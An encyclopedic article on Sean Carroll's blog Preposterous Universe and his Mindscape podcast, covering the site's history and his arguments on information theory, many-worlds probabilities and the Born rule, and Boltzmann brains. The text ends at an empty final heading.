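# Preposterous Universe, Sean Carroll's blog on physics and philosophy

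## What the blog is and how it became a home for a podcast

Preposterous Universe is the personal website of Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. It hosts his blog, which he started in 2004, and the pages and transcripts of his podcast, Mindscape, which he started in 2018. Nearly everything new on the site is now from the podcast. On both the blog and the podcast, Carroll has argued for many-worlds quantum mechanics (the view that every outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality). He has also argued against cosmological theories that predict a universe full of Boltzmann brains, observers that form through random fluctuations and remember a past that never happened. He later took up the question of whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, think as people do, and his view on it shifted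 in 2026.

Carroll wanted to study particle physics and gravity, but he became an astronomer because Harvard's physics department turned him down and its astronomy department took him, as he recalled in a 2024 obituary of his thesis adviser, the astrophysicist George Field. Their best-known paper together was about a version of electromagnetism that violates Lorentz invariance, so that one frame of reference is special. They also proposed testing the idea by looking at the polarization of light, which would rotate as the light crossed the universe if they were right. Carroll was at the University of Chicago when he began blogging and at Caltech by 2007. He is now Homewood Professor of Natural Philosophy at Johns Hopkins and has a second post at the Santa Fe Institute, according to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Sean Carroll*. His popular books include *From Eternity to Here*, on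 the arrow of time, and *Something Deeply Hidden*, on the foundations of quantum mechanics.

### From Blogspot to Discover and back

Carroll dates his first post to Leap Day 2004 in *About This Blog*, his short history of the site. He started on Blogspot, a free blogging service. The blog's name was a dig at string theory, which Brian Greene had presented to general readers in *The Elegant Universe*. That March, Carroll joked on Preposterous Universe (2004) that only a string theorist could find our universe elegant, and only by never going out to look at it.

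Physics was one of many subjects on Preposterous Universe. Over eleven days in June 2004, Carroll posted about explaining extra dimensions to a divinity student in a jazz club, buying a house, the philosopher John Rawls (whose classes he had sat in on as a graduate student) and the existence of God. In that last post he treated God as a hypothesis about how nature works, to be tested like any other, and concluded that it does badly as one. Some of the physics posts were technical. In March 2005 four cosmologists proposed to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe without dark energy, and three rebuttals appeared within days. Carroll explained on the blog that stretching in the cosmic fluid always slows the expansion, and that the proposed model had none of the twisting that could speed it up.

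In July 2005 Carroll closed the site and joined a group blog, Cosmic Variance. The physicist Jacques Distler (2005) announced the new blog on 18 July in a post also titled *Cosmic Variance*, and named five founders: Carroll, JoAnne Hewett, Clifford Johnson, Mark Trodden and Risa Wechsler. Physics World's *Blog life* (2007) listed all of them except Johnson. Writing for the American Physical Society in 2006, Carroll compared the blog's spirit to that of Quantum Diaries, which had recruited particle physicists to blog about their working lives and so shown the people behind an intimidating field. The group later moved to the website of Discover, a popular science magazine. Carroll announced the move in *Please Pardon the Interruption While We Sell Out to the Man*, under Barack Obama's 2008 slogan, "Change we can believe in".

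Carroll left Discover on 6 December 2012. In *Transition*, Carroll (2012) explained that he was happiest with the least responsibility and the most freedom to be idiosyncratic. If a month went by without a post, he did not want to feel that he was letting anyone down but himself. He said the move was essentially unrelated to Discover's recent site redesign. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that the science writers Phil Plait, Carl Zimmer and Ed Yong were also taking their blogs elsewhere in the same few weeks. On the new site, Carroll promised only "things that popped into my head".

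Surviving Blogspot pages show that Preposterous Universe was running in March 2004, more than fifteen months before the group blog Cosmic Variance began. People often call it an offshoot of Cosmic Variance, but that description fits only the 2012 site. The confusion is easy because Carroll copied his posts from both earlier blogs into the new one, so its archive has entries from 2004 next to entries that mention co-bloggers and Discover. Carroll himself got the dates wrong on the new site's history page, which said the original blog opened in 2008, three years after it closed. A reader pointed out the error in the site's first days.

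Mindscape began in 2018, according to *Sean M. Carroll*, a mirrored copy of his Wikipedia article.

### What appears there now

Essays have become rare. Carroll published the obituary of Field in August 2024 and no other essay until *Thanksgiving* (2025), which appeared on 27 November. *Thanksgiving* is about information and opens with an apology for the state of the site after a crash. It belongs to a series in which he gives thanks each November for an idea from science or mathematics, such as Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, in 2015. By his count the series was ten years old that year, but he skipped 2024. RSS Parrot's *Sean Carroll*, an automated relay of the blog's feed, had nothing newer in April 2026, and no essay for Thanksgiving 2026 has turned up.

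The podcast, by contrast, has an entry in Carroll's episode list for every one of the forty Mondays from 23 February to 23 November 2026: 28 interviews, 3 solo episodes and 9 monthly "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) episodes. Only interviews and solo episodes are numbered, so the count of 375 reached on 23 November excludes the AMAs.

The interviews range well beyond physics. In episode 375, *Karen Lutfey Spencer on Dying and How to Prepare for It*, Carroll (2026) talked to Spencer, who wrote a book on planning for the end of life. An interview a month earlier was about robots and computers made of DNA. Carroll also records solo episodes, usually about his own field. Of the three in that stretch of 2026, one was about quantum mechanics and two were about dark energy.

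Only supporters who subscribe through Patreon, a service for recurring donations, can submit questions for an AMA. They also get the episodes without advertisements. Carroll cuts their questions down to a manageable number. Introducing the November episode, Carroll (2026) said in *AMA* that his main test is "whether I have anything interesting to say about them", not whether the questions are good. He groups questions on the same topic, as he did that month with three people's questions about OpenAI's handling of its proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Others asked which superpower he would choose and how he decides when to believe a prediction that follows from the mathematics, given that he dismisses white holes. Because he selects questions this way, an AMA is quite a good guide to what Carroll currently has views on but a poor guide to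 what listeners wonder about.

Advertisers pay for the rest. The page for the November AMA has notices from five sponsors, and the page for episode 375 has notices from six. Listeners can also make a one-time donation through PayPal, from which "no tangible benefits accrue", according to the site.

### The essay on information

The 2025 Thanksgiving essay is typical of how Carroll writes for the blog. He takes a word that people use loosely, derives the formula behind it, and separates two meanings that people had confused.

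Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s, wanted to send trustworthy signals efficiently. He noticed how much of ordinary language is redundant. For example, "the" appears far more often than "axe", though both have three letters. He realized that less likely events convey more information. A reliable report that the Sun rose in the west this morning would be news of an astronomical catastrophe, while a report of the same length that it rose in the east would be news to almost nobody.

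To put a number on this, Shannon required that the information in two independent events add up. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm is the function that turns products into sums. Rarer events have to score higher, so the logarithm gets a minus sign:

I(x) = −log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the event x, and I(x) is its surprisal. Carroll doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but in base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain event has a surprisal of 0 bits, and the result of one fair coin toss, with p = 1/2, has a surprisal of 1 bit. An event with one chance in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, the same as ten heads in a row, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power.

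Shannon then averaged surprisal over everything that might happen, weighting each event by its probability:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For the fair coin, the average is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32, so the average is 0.47. Carroll says the mathematician John von Neumann advised Shannon to call this average entropy, partly because the formula already had that name in statistical mechanics, where Josiah Willard Gibbs had written it down in the 1870s. Von Neumann's other reason was that nobody really knows what entropy is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

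Engineers and physicists both use H, but they mean opposite things by "high information". An engineer designing a code wants the probabilities spread evenly, because the receiver then learns something from every symbol, so high entropy means high information. A physicist asks how much she already knows about the state of a system. She knows most when the probability is concentrated around one value, so for her high entropy means low information. She might measure what she knows by H_max − H, the gap between the largest possible entropy and the actual one, which Carroll calls accessible information in *Thanksgiving*. With the two coins, the engineer learns 1 bit from tossing the fair one and 0.47 bits from tossing the biased one. Before the toss, the physicist already has 0.53 bits of information about the biased coin and none about the fair one.

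Carroll had done much the same for the word "quanta" in 2023, arguing that quantum mechanics doesn't imply that reality is made of smallest possible pixels, as many people believe. His example is the harmonic oscillator, roughly a particle in a bowl-shaped valley of energy, whose definite energies come in evenly spaced steps. The theory describes the particle by a smooth wave function that obeys a smooth equation. The steps arise because the wave function must fall to zero far away on either side, and only certain shapes can do that while keeping a definite energy. A continuous violin string tied at both ends produces a fundamental note and a series of harmonics for the same reason.

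### Credence, and not knowing which one you are

Shannon's formula takes the probabilities as given. In the arguments Carroll is best known for, they are usually credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. It is hard to say where these credences come from. Carroll described the ordinary case, and then a much odder one, in a February 2026 episode of Mindscape with Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton.

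The ordinary case is dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. It might consist of weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs), axions, which are another hypothetical particle, or something else. Nobody knows, but Carroll said physicists have favourites because one candidate may fit better with other things they know. Their starting credences in the candidates are their priors. To apply Bayes' rule when data arrive, one multiplies the credence in each theory by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the credences so that they sum to 1.

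Carroll gave no figures, so the probabilities here are invented: 0.5 for WIMPs, 0.3 for axions and 0.2 for anything else. Suppose a detector with an even chance of catching WIMPs, and no chance of catching the others, finds nothing. Multiplying each probability by the chance of that result gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Axions are now the most probable, though no one has detected one. Surprisal gives the same answer. The result was 1 bit more surprising if WIMPs exist than if axions do, so the odds of WIMPs against axions shift by a factor of 2, from 5:3 to 5:6.

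Elga applies a related discipline to disagreements. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Elga, who takes the case from the philosopher David Christensen, thinks each should be as confident as they would have been before the meal if asked who would be right in such a disagreement. If they would have said 50/50 then, they should say 50/50 now. If the friend gives an impossible answer, such as that somebody owes minus $18, they would have expected the friend to be wrong in that situation, so they can stay confident. Other philosophers hold that whoever in fact reasoned correctly may stay confident. Elga replies that people who always side with themselves will build up an imaginary record of being right and conclude from it that they are the better reasoners.

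He consults the earlier self again in a stranger case. A Star Trek transporter destroys a traveller's body and sends the information in it to two ships, the Enterprise and the Potemkin, and each builds a duplicate. The receiving bays look exactly alike, so a copy who wakes in one can't tell which ship she is on. Even if she knew the position of every particle in the world and all of history from beginning to end, she arguably still wouldn't know. Uncertainty about who, where or when one is, called self-locating uncertainty, can remain after every objective question has an answer.

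Both copies see the same bay, so seeing it is equally probable on either ship, and updating on it leaves her credences unchanged. Carroll proposed 50/50 and asked what else it could be, and Elga agreed. Elga then changed the case to a hundred copies, one on the Enterprise, where something pleasant awaits, and ninety-nine on Potemkins, where something unpleasant does. Should the traveller feel, as she steps in, the way she would about a 50 percent chance of a bad experience, or a 99 percent chance? Facts about the future can't settle this, because she already knows for certain what will happen on every ship.

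Giving each copy the same credence makes it 99 percent, but she couldn't get that rule from anything she could observe in the bay. In quantum mechanics, even how to count is disputed. Carroll asked whether it matters how "thick" each world is if measuring an electron's spin leaves one world where the result is up and another where it is down.

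## Many-worlds quantum mechanics and where its probabilities come from

The question of how much a world's thickness should count matters only if there are other worlds. In June 2014, Carroll gave his reasons for believing in them in *Why the Many-Worlds Formulation of Quantum Mechanics Is Probably Correct*. The idea dates from 1957, when the physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping the basic equation of quantum mechanics and dropping the special rules for measurement.

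### How the worlds arise

Measuring an electron's spin always gives either up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition of the two, which means it isn't secretly in one state or the other. Its wave function then assigns each outcome a number called an amplitude. Wave functions are vectors in a mathematical space called Hilbert space, and they change over time according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic.

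Carroll adds only that measuring devices and people obey the same equation. Take a device that works: an up electron moves its display from "ready" to "up", and a down electron moves it to "down". Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, what happens to a superposition is the sum of what happens to its parts:

(up + down; display "ready") → (up; display "up") + (down; display "down")

The display and the electron are now entangled, so neither has a state of its own. A person who reads the display becomes entangled with them too. The wave function then contains one observer who saw up and another who saw down, and neither sees both.

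That isn't yet enough for two worlds, because parts of a wave function can interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do. Decoherence stops this interference. Photons and air molecules constantly hit the display and scatter differently depending on what it shows, so the surroundings quickly become entangled with it too. Interference requires the parts to line up precisely, which a physicist can arrange for a single electron, but nobody can retrieve every photon that has scattered off the display. Once the surroundings are entangled, each part evolves as if the other didn't exist, and Carroll calls the parts branches, or worlds.

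Describing two copies of the universe in classical mechanics would require doubling the space of possible states. Hilbert space, the space of possible states in quantum mechanics, already includes states that describe both. Carroll therefore thinks the worlds follow from the theory without a separate assumption that they exist, and that anyone who wants to get rid of them has to change the theory.

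### Ways to avoid them

Carroll (2015), in *The Wrong Objections to the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, responded to the popular complaint that nobody can test a theory about unobservable worlds. He argued that the worlds are a prediction of the theory, and that every theory makes some predictions nobody can check. For example, no one can confirm that Einstein's equation held at a particular event a billion light years away. But physicists can test what many-worlds assumes by looking for violations of the Schrödinger equation.

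Some rival theories do predict violations, such as dynamical-collapse theories, in which the wave function occasionally collapses at random. Hidden-variable theories keep the equation but add quantities that determine what an experimenter sees. In the 2014 post, Carroll called both strategies "anger". He used "denial" for the view that a quantum state describes nothing real and is only a way to keep track of what observers should expect. He admitted he was being polemical. Denial is harder for his argument to answer, because the many worlds follow only if the wave function is real. Someone who thinks the wave function is only a tool for tracking expectations can accept every equation above and still believe in one world.

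Jacob Barandes, who works on the philosophy of physics at Harvard, has a more detailed one-world account. In it, a system always has a definite configuration, such as an arrangement of particles, which changes according to probabilistic laws. The wave function is a tool for calculating. The laws are "indivisible", meaning they connect a starting configuration to later ones but generally can't be broken down into a chain of probabilities for the moments in between. Because Barandes starts with probability, he doesn't have to find it in a deterministic theory, but he does have to accept an unfamiliar kind of law.

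Most physicists do not accept many-worlds. Carroll discussed a new survey of physicists in episode 355 of Mindscape, *Looking Quantum Mechanics in the Eyeball* (May 2026). The cosmologist Niayesh Afshordi, the science communicator Phil Halper and two colleagues ran the survey for the American Physical Society. About a third of respondents chose the Copenhagen interpretation, and Carroll thought many-worlds came second. The survey defined Copenhagen as the view that a wave function collapses to one state when someone measures the object. Carroll objects that nobody in that camp has defined "measure". He suspects that most who chose it don't share the radical view of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who denied that the wave function is real.

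### What a probability could mean

The Born rule is how physicists get predictions out of a wave function:

probability of an outcome = |amplitude|²

Textbooks postulate the Born rule, which says that probabilities are given by the wave function squared. Everett's version has no such postulate, and it is hard to see where probabilities could come from. Before measuring a spin, an observer who knows the wave function knows that one successor will see up and another will see down. In *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared* (2014), Carroll argued that the squaring is easier to explain than why there are probabilities at all, the question "Whence probability?" Gleason's theorem shows, roughly, that the Born rule is the only consistent probability rule that depends on the wave function alone.

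David Deutsch and David Wallace had used decision theory to argue that a rational person in a branching universe would bet as if the Born rule held. Wojciech Zurek had derived the rule from symmetries of quantum states. Carroll likes both approaches but thinks the decision-theory argument sidesteps the question, and Zurek's derivation doesn't explain why a deterministic theory should have probabilities at all.

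Carroll and Charles Sebens, then a graduate student in philosophy at Michigan, built on a suggestion by the physicist Lev Vaidman that the uncertainty comes after the measurement. A measuring device decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a human brain takes tens of milliseconds to register anything. In between, the world has already split, leaving identical copies of the observer on different branches. Each could know the whole wave function and still not know which copy she is, like Elga's traveller in the receiving bay. She has no time to think about it, but Sebens and Carroll say there is still a fact about what her credences ought to be, which she can work out beforehand or afterwards.

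In Carroll and Sebens (2014), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, the test case is a spin with unequal amplitudes:

√(1/3) (up) + √(2/3) (down)

The Born rule assigns a probability of 1/3 to up and 2/3 to down, and experiments agree with it. But neither copy of the observer can feel the amplitude of her branch. If she assigns equal credence to being each copy, as Elga recommends for duplicates, each result gets a probability of 1/2, and experiments would already have refuted many-worlds.

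### From one principle to the Born rule

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue against branch-counting with a thought experiment. Alice's device measures a spin with equal amplitudes for up and down, and she hasn't looked at the result yet. There are two branches, so branch-counting gives down a credence of 1/2. Bob's device then measures a second particle, but only on the branch where Alice's result was up. That branch splits, making three in total, so the credence in down falls to 1/3 even though nothing has happened to Alice, her particle or her device.

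Sebens and Carroll conclude that Alice should ignore Bob. Their Epistemic Separability Principle applies to an agent who knows that she and all her copies are in certain parts of the universe. Her credence in being in a particular part should be the same in any universe that contains those parts in the same states and has no copies of her elsewhere. Carroll's example is that moving rocks on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy shouldn't change the probabilities in your lab. For quantum measurements they use a narrower version, in which Alice's credence in a recorded result depends only on the joint state of herself and the detector. This state is a reduced density matrix, which describes only part of a system but still contains the squared amplitudes.

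The proof starts with equal amplitudes and two displays. One shows "up" or "down", and the other shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. The next step is to suppose that the second display is wired the other way round.

- Alice's credence in up is the same under both wirings, because the second display is irrelevant to the first. So is her credence in down.
- Her credence in a heart is also the same, because the first display is irrelevant to the second.
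- A heart goes with up under the first wiring and with down under the second.

Up and down must therefore have equal credence, 1/2 each. The argument would fail with amplitudes of √(1/3) and √(2/3), because the heart would have a squared amplitude of 1/3 under one wiring and 2/3 under the other. The joint state of Alice and the second display would therefore differ between the two wirings, and the principle wouldn't apply.

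To handle the unequal case, Sebens and Carroll borrow a step from Zurek and split the larger branch. Suppose that on the down branch a device measures another particle, with equal amplitudes for its two results, and that the second display now has three symbols:

√(1/3) (up, heart) + √(1/3) (down, diamond) + √(1/3) (down, spade)

The amplitudes match because √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), so the rewiring argument applies again. Swapping the heart and the diamond changes neither Alice's credence in up nor her credence in a diamond. After the swap, the diamond is on the up branch, so the two credences must be equal. Swapping the heart and the spade shows that her credence in a spade also equals her credence in up. Each of the three branches therefore gets 1/3, and down gets 2/3 because two of them are down branches.

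The extra measurement changed nothing about Alice or the first display, so by the principle her credences were also 1/3 and 2/3 before it, which matches the Born rule. Counting branches would have assigned "up" a credence of 1/2 before the split and 1/3 after. Other fractions need more pieces, and the method strictly covers only squared amplitudes whose ratio is rational. Rational ratios can approximate any other ratio as closely as desired, so Carroll and Sebens consider the rule established in general.

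In July 2014 Carroll wrote that the project had raised his own credence in many-worlds from "pretty high" to "extremely high indeed".

### Is the principle more than a stipulation?

The mathematics is fairly simple, and critics have mostly objected to the principle. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) raises the suspicion that Sebens and Carroll designed it to produce the result they wanted. Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, argue more specifically that the quantum version is not a special case of the general principle, contrary to what Sebens and Carroll say, so the general principle's plausibility does not support it. Its only support is the success of quantum mechanics, and physicists need the Born rule to establish that success. If they are right, the derivation shows that many-worlds can accommodate the Born rule but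 gives no independent reason to expect it.

The worry has some force even on Sebens and Carroll's own account. They restrict the general principle to changes that create no further copies of the agent elsewhere. But Bob's measurement creates another Alice, and so does the split in the proof. In Elga's transporter case, adding copies on Potemkins changed the traveller's credence. Sebens and Carroll reply that the restriction is meant to stop the general principle from requiring a credence of zero for new copies, and that this problem doesn't arise when a branch splits. They concede that this reply doesn't fully defend the principle, and they call their derivation "provisional".

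Other critics doubt that there are two Alices. The wave function just after the measurement can be written as one Alice next to a divided world or as two Alices in two worlds, and the two expressions are mathematically identical. Sebens and Carroll choose the second reading and accept that people on Earth are constantly branching because of events in Andromeda. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, objected that they hadn't explained carefully enough how physical events correspond to the equations, and thought such problems would probably make the approach fail. Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, argues that splitting everyone everywhere loses the amplitudes that the Born rule needs, because when two entangled particles are far apart, the local state of each copy of the distant observer doesn't include them.

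No direct reply to Dawid and Friederich from Sebens or Carroll has turned up, but Steeger and Read defend derivations of this type, including Sebens and Carroll's, against earlier charges of circularity. They propose starting from the conditions under which branches are isolated from one another, because believers in many-worlds should be certain of those conditions.

Carroll has since extended the idea of self-location. Mikkel Bennedsen, a listener, asked him about this for the October 2026 AMA after watching his conversation with Brian Greene, the World Science Festival's *Exploring the Deep Mysteries of Physics*. As Bennedsen understood it, Carroll had suggested that someone with 40 percent credence in WIMPs could think of herself as unsure whether she is in a WIMP world or an axion world. Bennedsen asked what happens if the true theory rules out WIMPs, so that no WIMP world exists.

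The 2014 paper avoids this difficulty by making every credence about location conditional on being in a given universe and treating uncertainty about which universe is real separately. If both kinds of uncertainty were self-locating, the places one might be would include worlds that may be impossible. For example, someone unsure whether a large number is prime isn't unsure where she is, because the answer is the same in every world.

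### Finding space in Hilbert space

By May 2026 Carroll saw two big open questions about many-worlds, and thought probability was the better understood one. The other is why each branch looks like objects arranged in space. In 2014 he considered a related problem essentially solved, that of why the universe splits into worlds where a cat is awake or asleep and not into worlds with a blend of the two. The solution is that some states survive contact with their surroundings, but it assumes particles and fields that interact at places in space. A commenter called Marko objected that year that interactions might not be local in a quantum theory of gravity. Carroll now wants to derive the places in space instead of assuming them.

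Carroll doesn't think position is fundamental. A physicist can write an electron's wave function in terms of position or momentum, and can convert either form into the other without losing information. Carroll compares this to writing the same number in base 10 or base 2. Two particles share a single wave function that depends on both positions, so it needs six dimensions, not three. At the fundamental level, he thinks there is only a vector moving through Hilbert space, plus the Hamiltonian, which determines how it moves. Hilbert spaces of the same dimension all have the same structure, so the space alone doesn't determine where objects such as cats and boxes are.

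Carroll and his former student Ashmeet Singh call the task of dividing this whole into sensible parts quantum mereology. There are infinitely many ways to do it. Carroll relies on a result by Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard about divisions that resemble ordinary space, where poking one region affects its neighbours first. Most Hamiltonians allow no such division, and when one exists it is essentially unique. Other researchers have argued that this approach needs an extra ingredient, and Carroll allows that it might. He and Singh proposed two further tests for separating an object from its surroundings. A localized object should stay localized, and once in a definite, classical-looking state it shouldn't keep becoming entangled with the air and light around it.

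Carroll calls these results tiny compared with the world he wants to recover. They also depend on the state vector changing over time. The most direct way of combining quantum mechanics with general relativity leads to the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, in which the quantum state doesn't change with time. Time would then have to emerge from something else. If recovering time requires already having objects and space, and finding those requires time, the project is stuck. Carroll is exploring ways around this, including a proposal by Carlo Rovelli and Alain Connes for recovering time from the quantum state. If many-worlds turns out to be wrong, he expects it to fail in the search for structure.

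## Boltzmann brains and reasoning from one's own existence

Even without the branching of many-worlds, a universe that lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating at random will contain duplicates of an observer. Nearly all of them would have false memories. In Mindscape's *AMA July 2026* (2026), Carroll called this a potential disaster for the standard model of cosmology and complained that hardly anyone was working on it.

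### How fluctuations could outnumber people

In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann was explaining why entropy increases. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, so an ordered system almost always becomes disordered. But a system that stays at a steady temperature for ever will occasionally fall back into order by chance. A state with entropy ΔS below the maximum has only e^(−ΔS) times as many arrangements, so

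probability of a drop of ΔS ∝ e^(−ΔS)

Boltzmann suggested that our galaxy might be a random fluctuation to low entropy in an eternal universe. In 1931 Arthur Eddington objected that small drops in entropy are exponentially more common than large ones, so such a universe would almost always produce a mathematical physicist without a galaxy around him. In the 2000s Andy Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo pointed out that a brain alone would require an even smaller drop than a whole physicist, and so would be more common still.

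This was only a curiosity until 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space. It is the Λ (lambda) in ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model. If it never changes, the universe will empty out into de Sitter space. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that de Sitter space has a small temperature, so it looks a lot like Boltzmann's eternal, fluctuating universe.

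Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimated how many brains would form. A brain needs at least about 10²⁴ protons and neutrons, each with a mass worth about 10⁹ electronvolts of energy. The thermal particles in de Sitter space carry about 10⁻³³ electronvolts apiece, so it takes 10⁴² of them to make one proton and about 10⁶⁶ to make a brain. The entropy of such a thin gas is roughly its number of particles, so it falls by about 10⁶⁶, and brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). Carroll then compared two universes, both about as large as the part we can observe:

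| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10¹⁸ (about the present age) | e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically 0 | about e^(10¹²²) |

The low estimate for ordinary observers is the number of people who have ever lived, and the high one allows for enormous numbers of simulated minds. Both are negligible next to e^(10¹²²), and the exact definition of a brain doesn't matter either. The result depends on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts long enough for that to happen.

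On Earth, evolution is a much more likely source of brains than chance, because the low entropy of the early universe left Earth very far from equilibrium. Starting from equilibrium, however, chance would have to produce a whole biosphere before evolution could begin, and that requires a far larger drop in entropy than producing a single brain.

### The argument from cognitive instability

Many cosmologists reject universe B because a typical observer in it would be a lone brain in empty space, and they can see that they aren't. Carroll agrees that they should reject it but thinks this reason is wrong. He knows he isn't a lone brain. But universe B also contains vast numbers of fluctuations with arms, legs, offices and memories of a career in physics. The problem, he said in July 2026, is not a Boltzmann brain but "a Boltzmann you". His argument goes as follows:

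1. Suppose an observer's data support a cosmology in which nearly everyone with exactly those data is a random fluctuation.
2. Nothing in the data tells her which of these people she is, so she is almost certainly a fluctuation.
3. A fluctuation's memories and records have no reliable connection to anything outside it, so her data are noise. So is what she thinks she knows about physics.
4. Noise doesn't support any theory, including the cosmology in step 1.

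Such a cosmology could be true, but nobody could have good reason to believe it. Carroll, following the philosopher David Albert, calls it cognitively unstable.

More observations don't help. Suppose she points a radio telescope at the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, and finds it still there a second later. A random fluctuation should have vanished by then, but in universe B, nearly everyone who remembers checking a second time is also a fluctuation, and that memory is part of the fluctuation. Carroll therefore recommends giving such theories a credence of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any data.

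### Do we have to be typical?

The cosmologists' version of the argument assumes that we should expect to be typical of all observers. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki criticized this assumption with an example about Jupiter. Suppose biochemists calculate a 50 percent chance that intelligent life exists in Jupiter's atmosphere, in which case there would be 10¹² Jovians. If the Jovians exist, humans are less than 1 percent of the solar system's intelligent observers. Someone who expects to be typical would therefore treat being human as strong evidence against Jovians, and become more than 99 percent sure that there are none without looking at Jupiter.

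Carroll accepts this objection, but it does not defeat his own argument. Step 2 treats the observer as a random member of the group of everyone who has exactly her data, and that group includes no Jovians. He takes this rule from the statistician Radford Neal, who called it full non-indexical conditioning.

Hartle and Srednicki have a second proposal that does threaten step 2. They think a cosmological theory should come with a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability of being each observer in it. A theorist could then accept universe B and put all the probability on the ordinary observers. Carroll thinks this is cheating, because it selects people by whether their memories are accurate, which they have no way of knowing.

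Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agreed that these theories are unstable but argued that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. That reasoning works only if the observer's data are less probable in universe B than in universe A. They are less probable if she counts as a random draw from all observers, because most observers in universe B see nothing so orderly. But if she should compare herself only with people who have her data, the data aren't evidence against universe B, which is certain to contain some of those people. So whether Carroll needs cognitive instability depends on which observers she should compare herself with.

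### Elga's replies

Adam Elga, the philosopher who devised the transporter case, raised a different difficulty when Carroll interviewed him in February 2026. He compared the argument to the case of a patient who remembers a doctor telling her that she hallucinates memories of doctors. If she believes the memory, she shouldn't trust it, but if she dismisses it, she has no reason to think her memory is bad and should trust it again. Someone who reasons her way to being a Boltzmann brain has the same problem, because once she distrusts her physics, she has no reason left to think she is one.

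Elga thinks there is a way to stop. If an X-ray machine pointed at its own insides showed a fried egg, people would conclude that the machine is unreliable and that they don't know what is inside, and they could go on thinking so indefinitely. Likewise, someone faced with universe B could conclude that she knows nothing about cosmology, or that cosmologists have made a mistake somewhere. Elga dislikes these conclusions too, but they are stable. The instability therefore means that we can't both trust science and accept universe B, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up.

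Carroll said there was almost no difference between them. He can't rule out being a Boltzmann brain, just as he can't rule out an evil demon, but he can look for a cosmology without Boltzmann brains and give it 99 percent credence. His choice is practical, and he says in the 2017 paper that "pragmatic grounds" would be enough.

Early in the interview, Elga had also promised a way out based on "level splitting". A level splitter might be confident that it will rain tomorrow, despite the forecaster's disagreement, while also thinking that the rational credence is 50/50. In cosmology, she could believe in universe B while admitting that her evidence doesn't support it. All four steps of the argument could then be correct without her having to change her mind. Elga predicted that Carroll wouldn't like the idea and didn't return to it by name. It is not much use to a cosmologist looking for reasons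 to believe a theory, because it only allows her to keep a belief she already has.

A more promising suggestion is that being an ordinary human is more plausible, before any evidence, than being a randomly created and deluded brain. Most people already reason this way about being a brain in a vat. They could then accept ΛCDM, Boltzmann brains included, and still believe they aren't Boltzmann brains themselves. Carroll replied that even if an observer's entire past, billions of years of it, were real, most such observers in universe B would still find the rest of the universe missing tomorrow, and he asked why any of them should assume she is an exception.

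Elga answered by imagining a world that consists only of a sequence of ons and offs. If every sequence is equally probable at the start, a thousand ons in a row are no evidence about what comes next. Anyone who learns from experience must already have favoured orderly sequences, so a bias towards orderly predicaments may be no worse. Carroll thought the physics of universe B might supply its own probabilities, and the discussion ended there. Elga's argument seems to be the best reply to Carroll, who also relies on a prior that no evidence supports. Elga's prior rules out only a position within a universe, rather than the whole universe as Carroll's does, so it leaves more of cosmology for astronomers to settle.

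### Which moment to start from

Carroll's distinction between ordinary observers and fluctuations relies on the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so if a physicist knows only the present state of a room, the calculation that gives higher entropy tomorrow also gives higher entropy yesterday. That would make the room a fluctuation. The past hypothesis prevents this conclusion.

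In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) argue that both sides make the same arbitrary choice. Each fixes the entropy of the universe at a single moment and works out the rest from there. They conclude that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the second law are equally legitimate, or equally illegitimate. They also warn of circular reasoning. Physicists believe in a low-entropy past because of records such as the microwave background, but they can trust those records only if the past had low entropy.

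Carroll already concedes that no evidence can settle the matter, so this has a limited effect on his argument, though it does mean he can't use the second law as independent support. But choosing the Big Bang as the starting point doesn't solve his problem, because a ΛCDM universe begins with low entropy and may still have an endless future full of fluctuations.

Norton (2022) argues in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain* that the hypothesis lacks the physical foundation that Boltzmann's own arguments had.

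### Two ways to get rid of the brains

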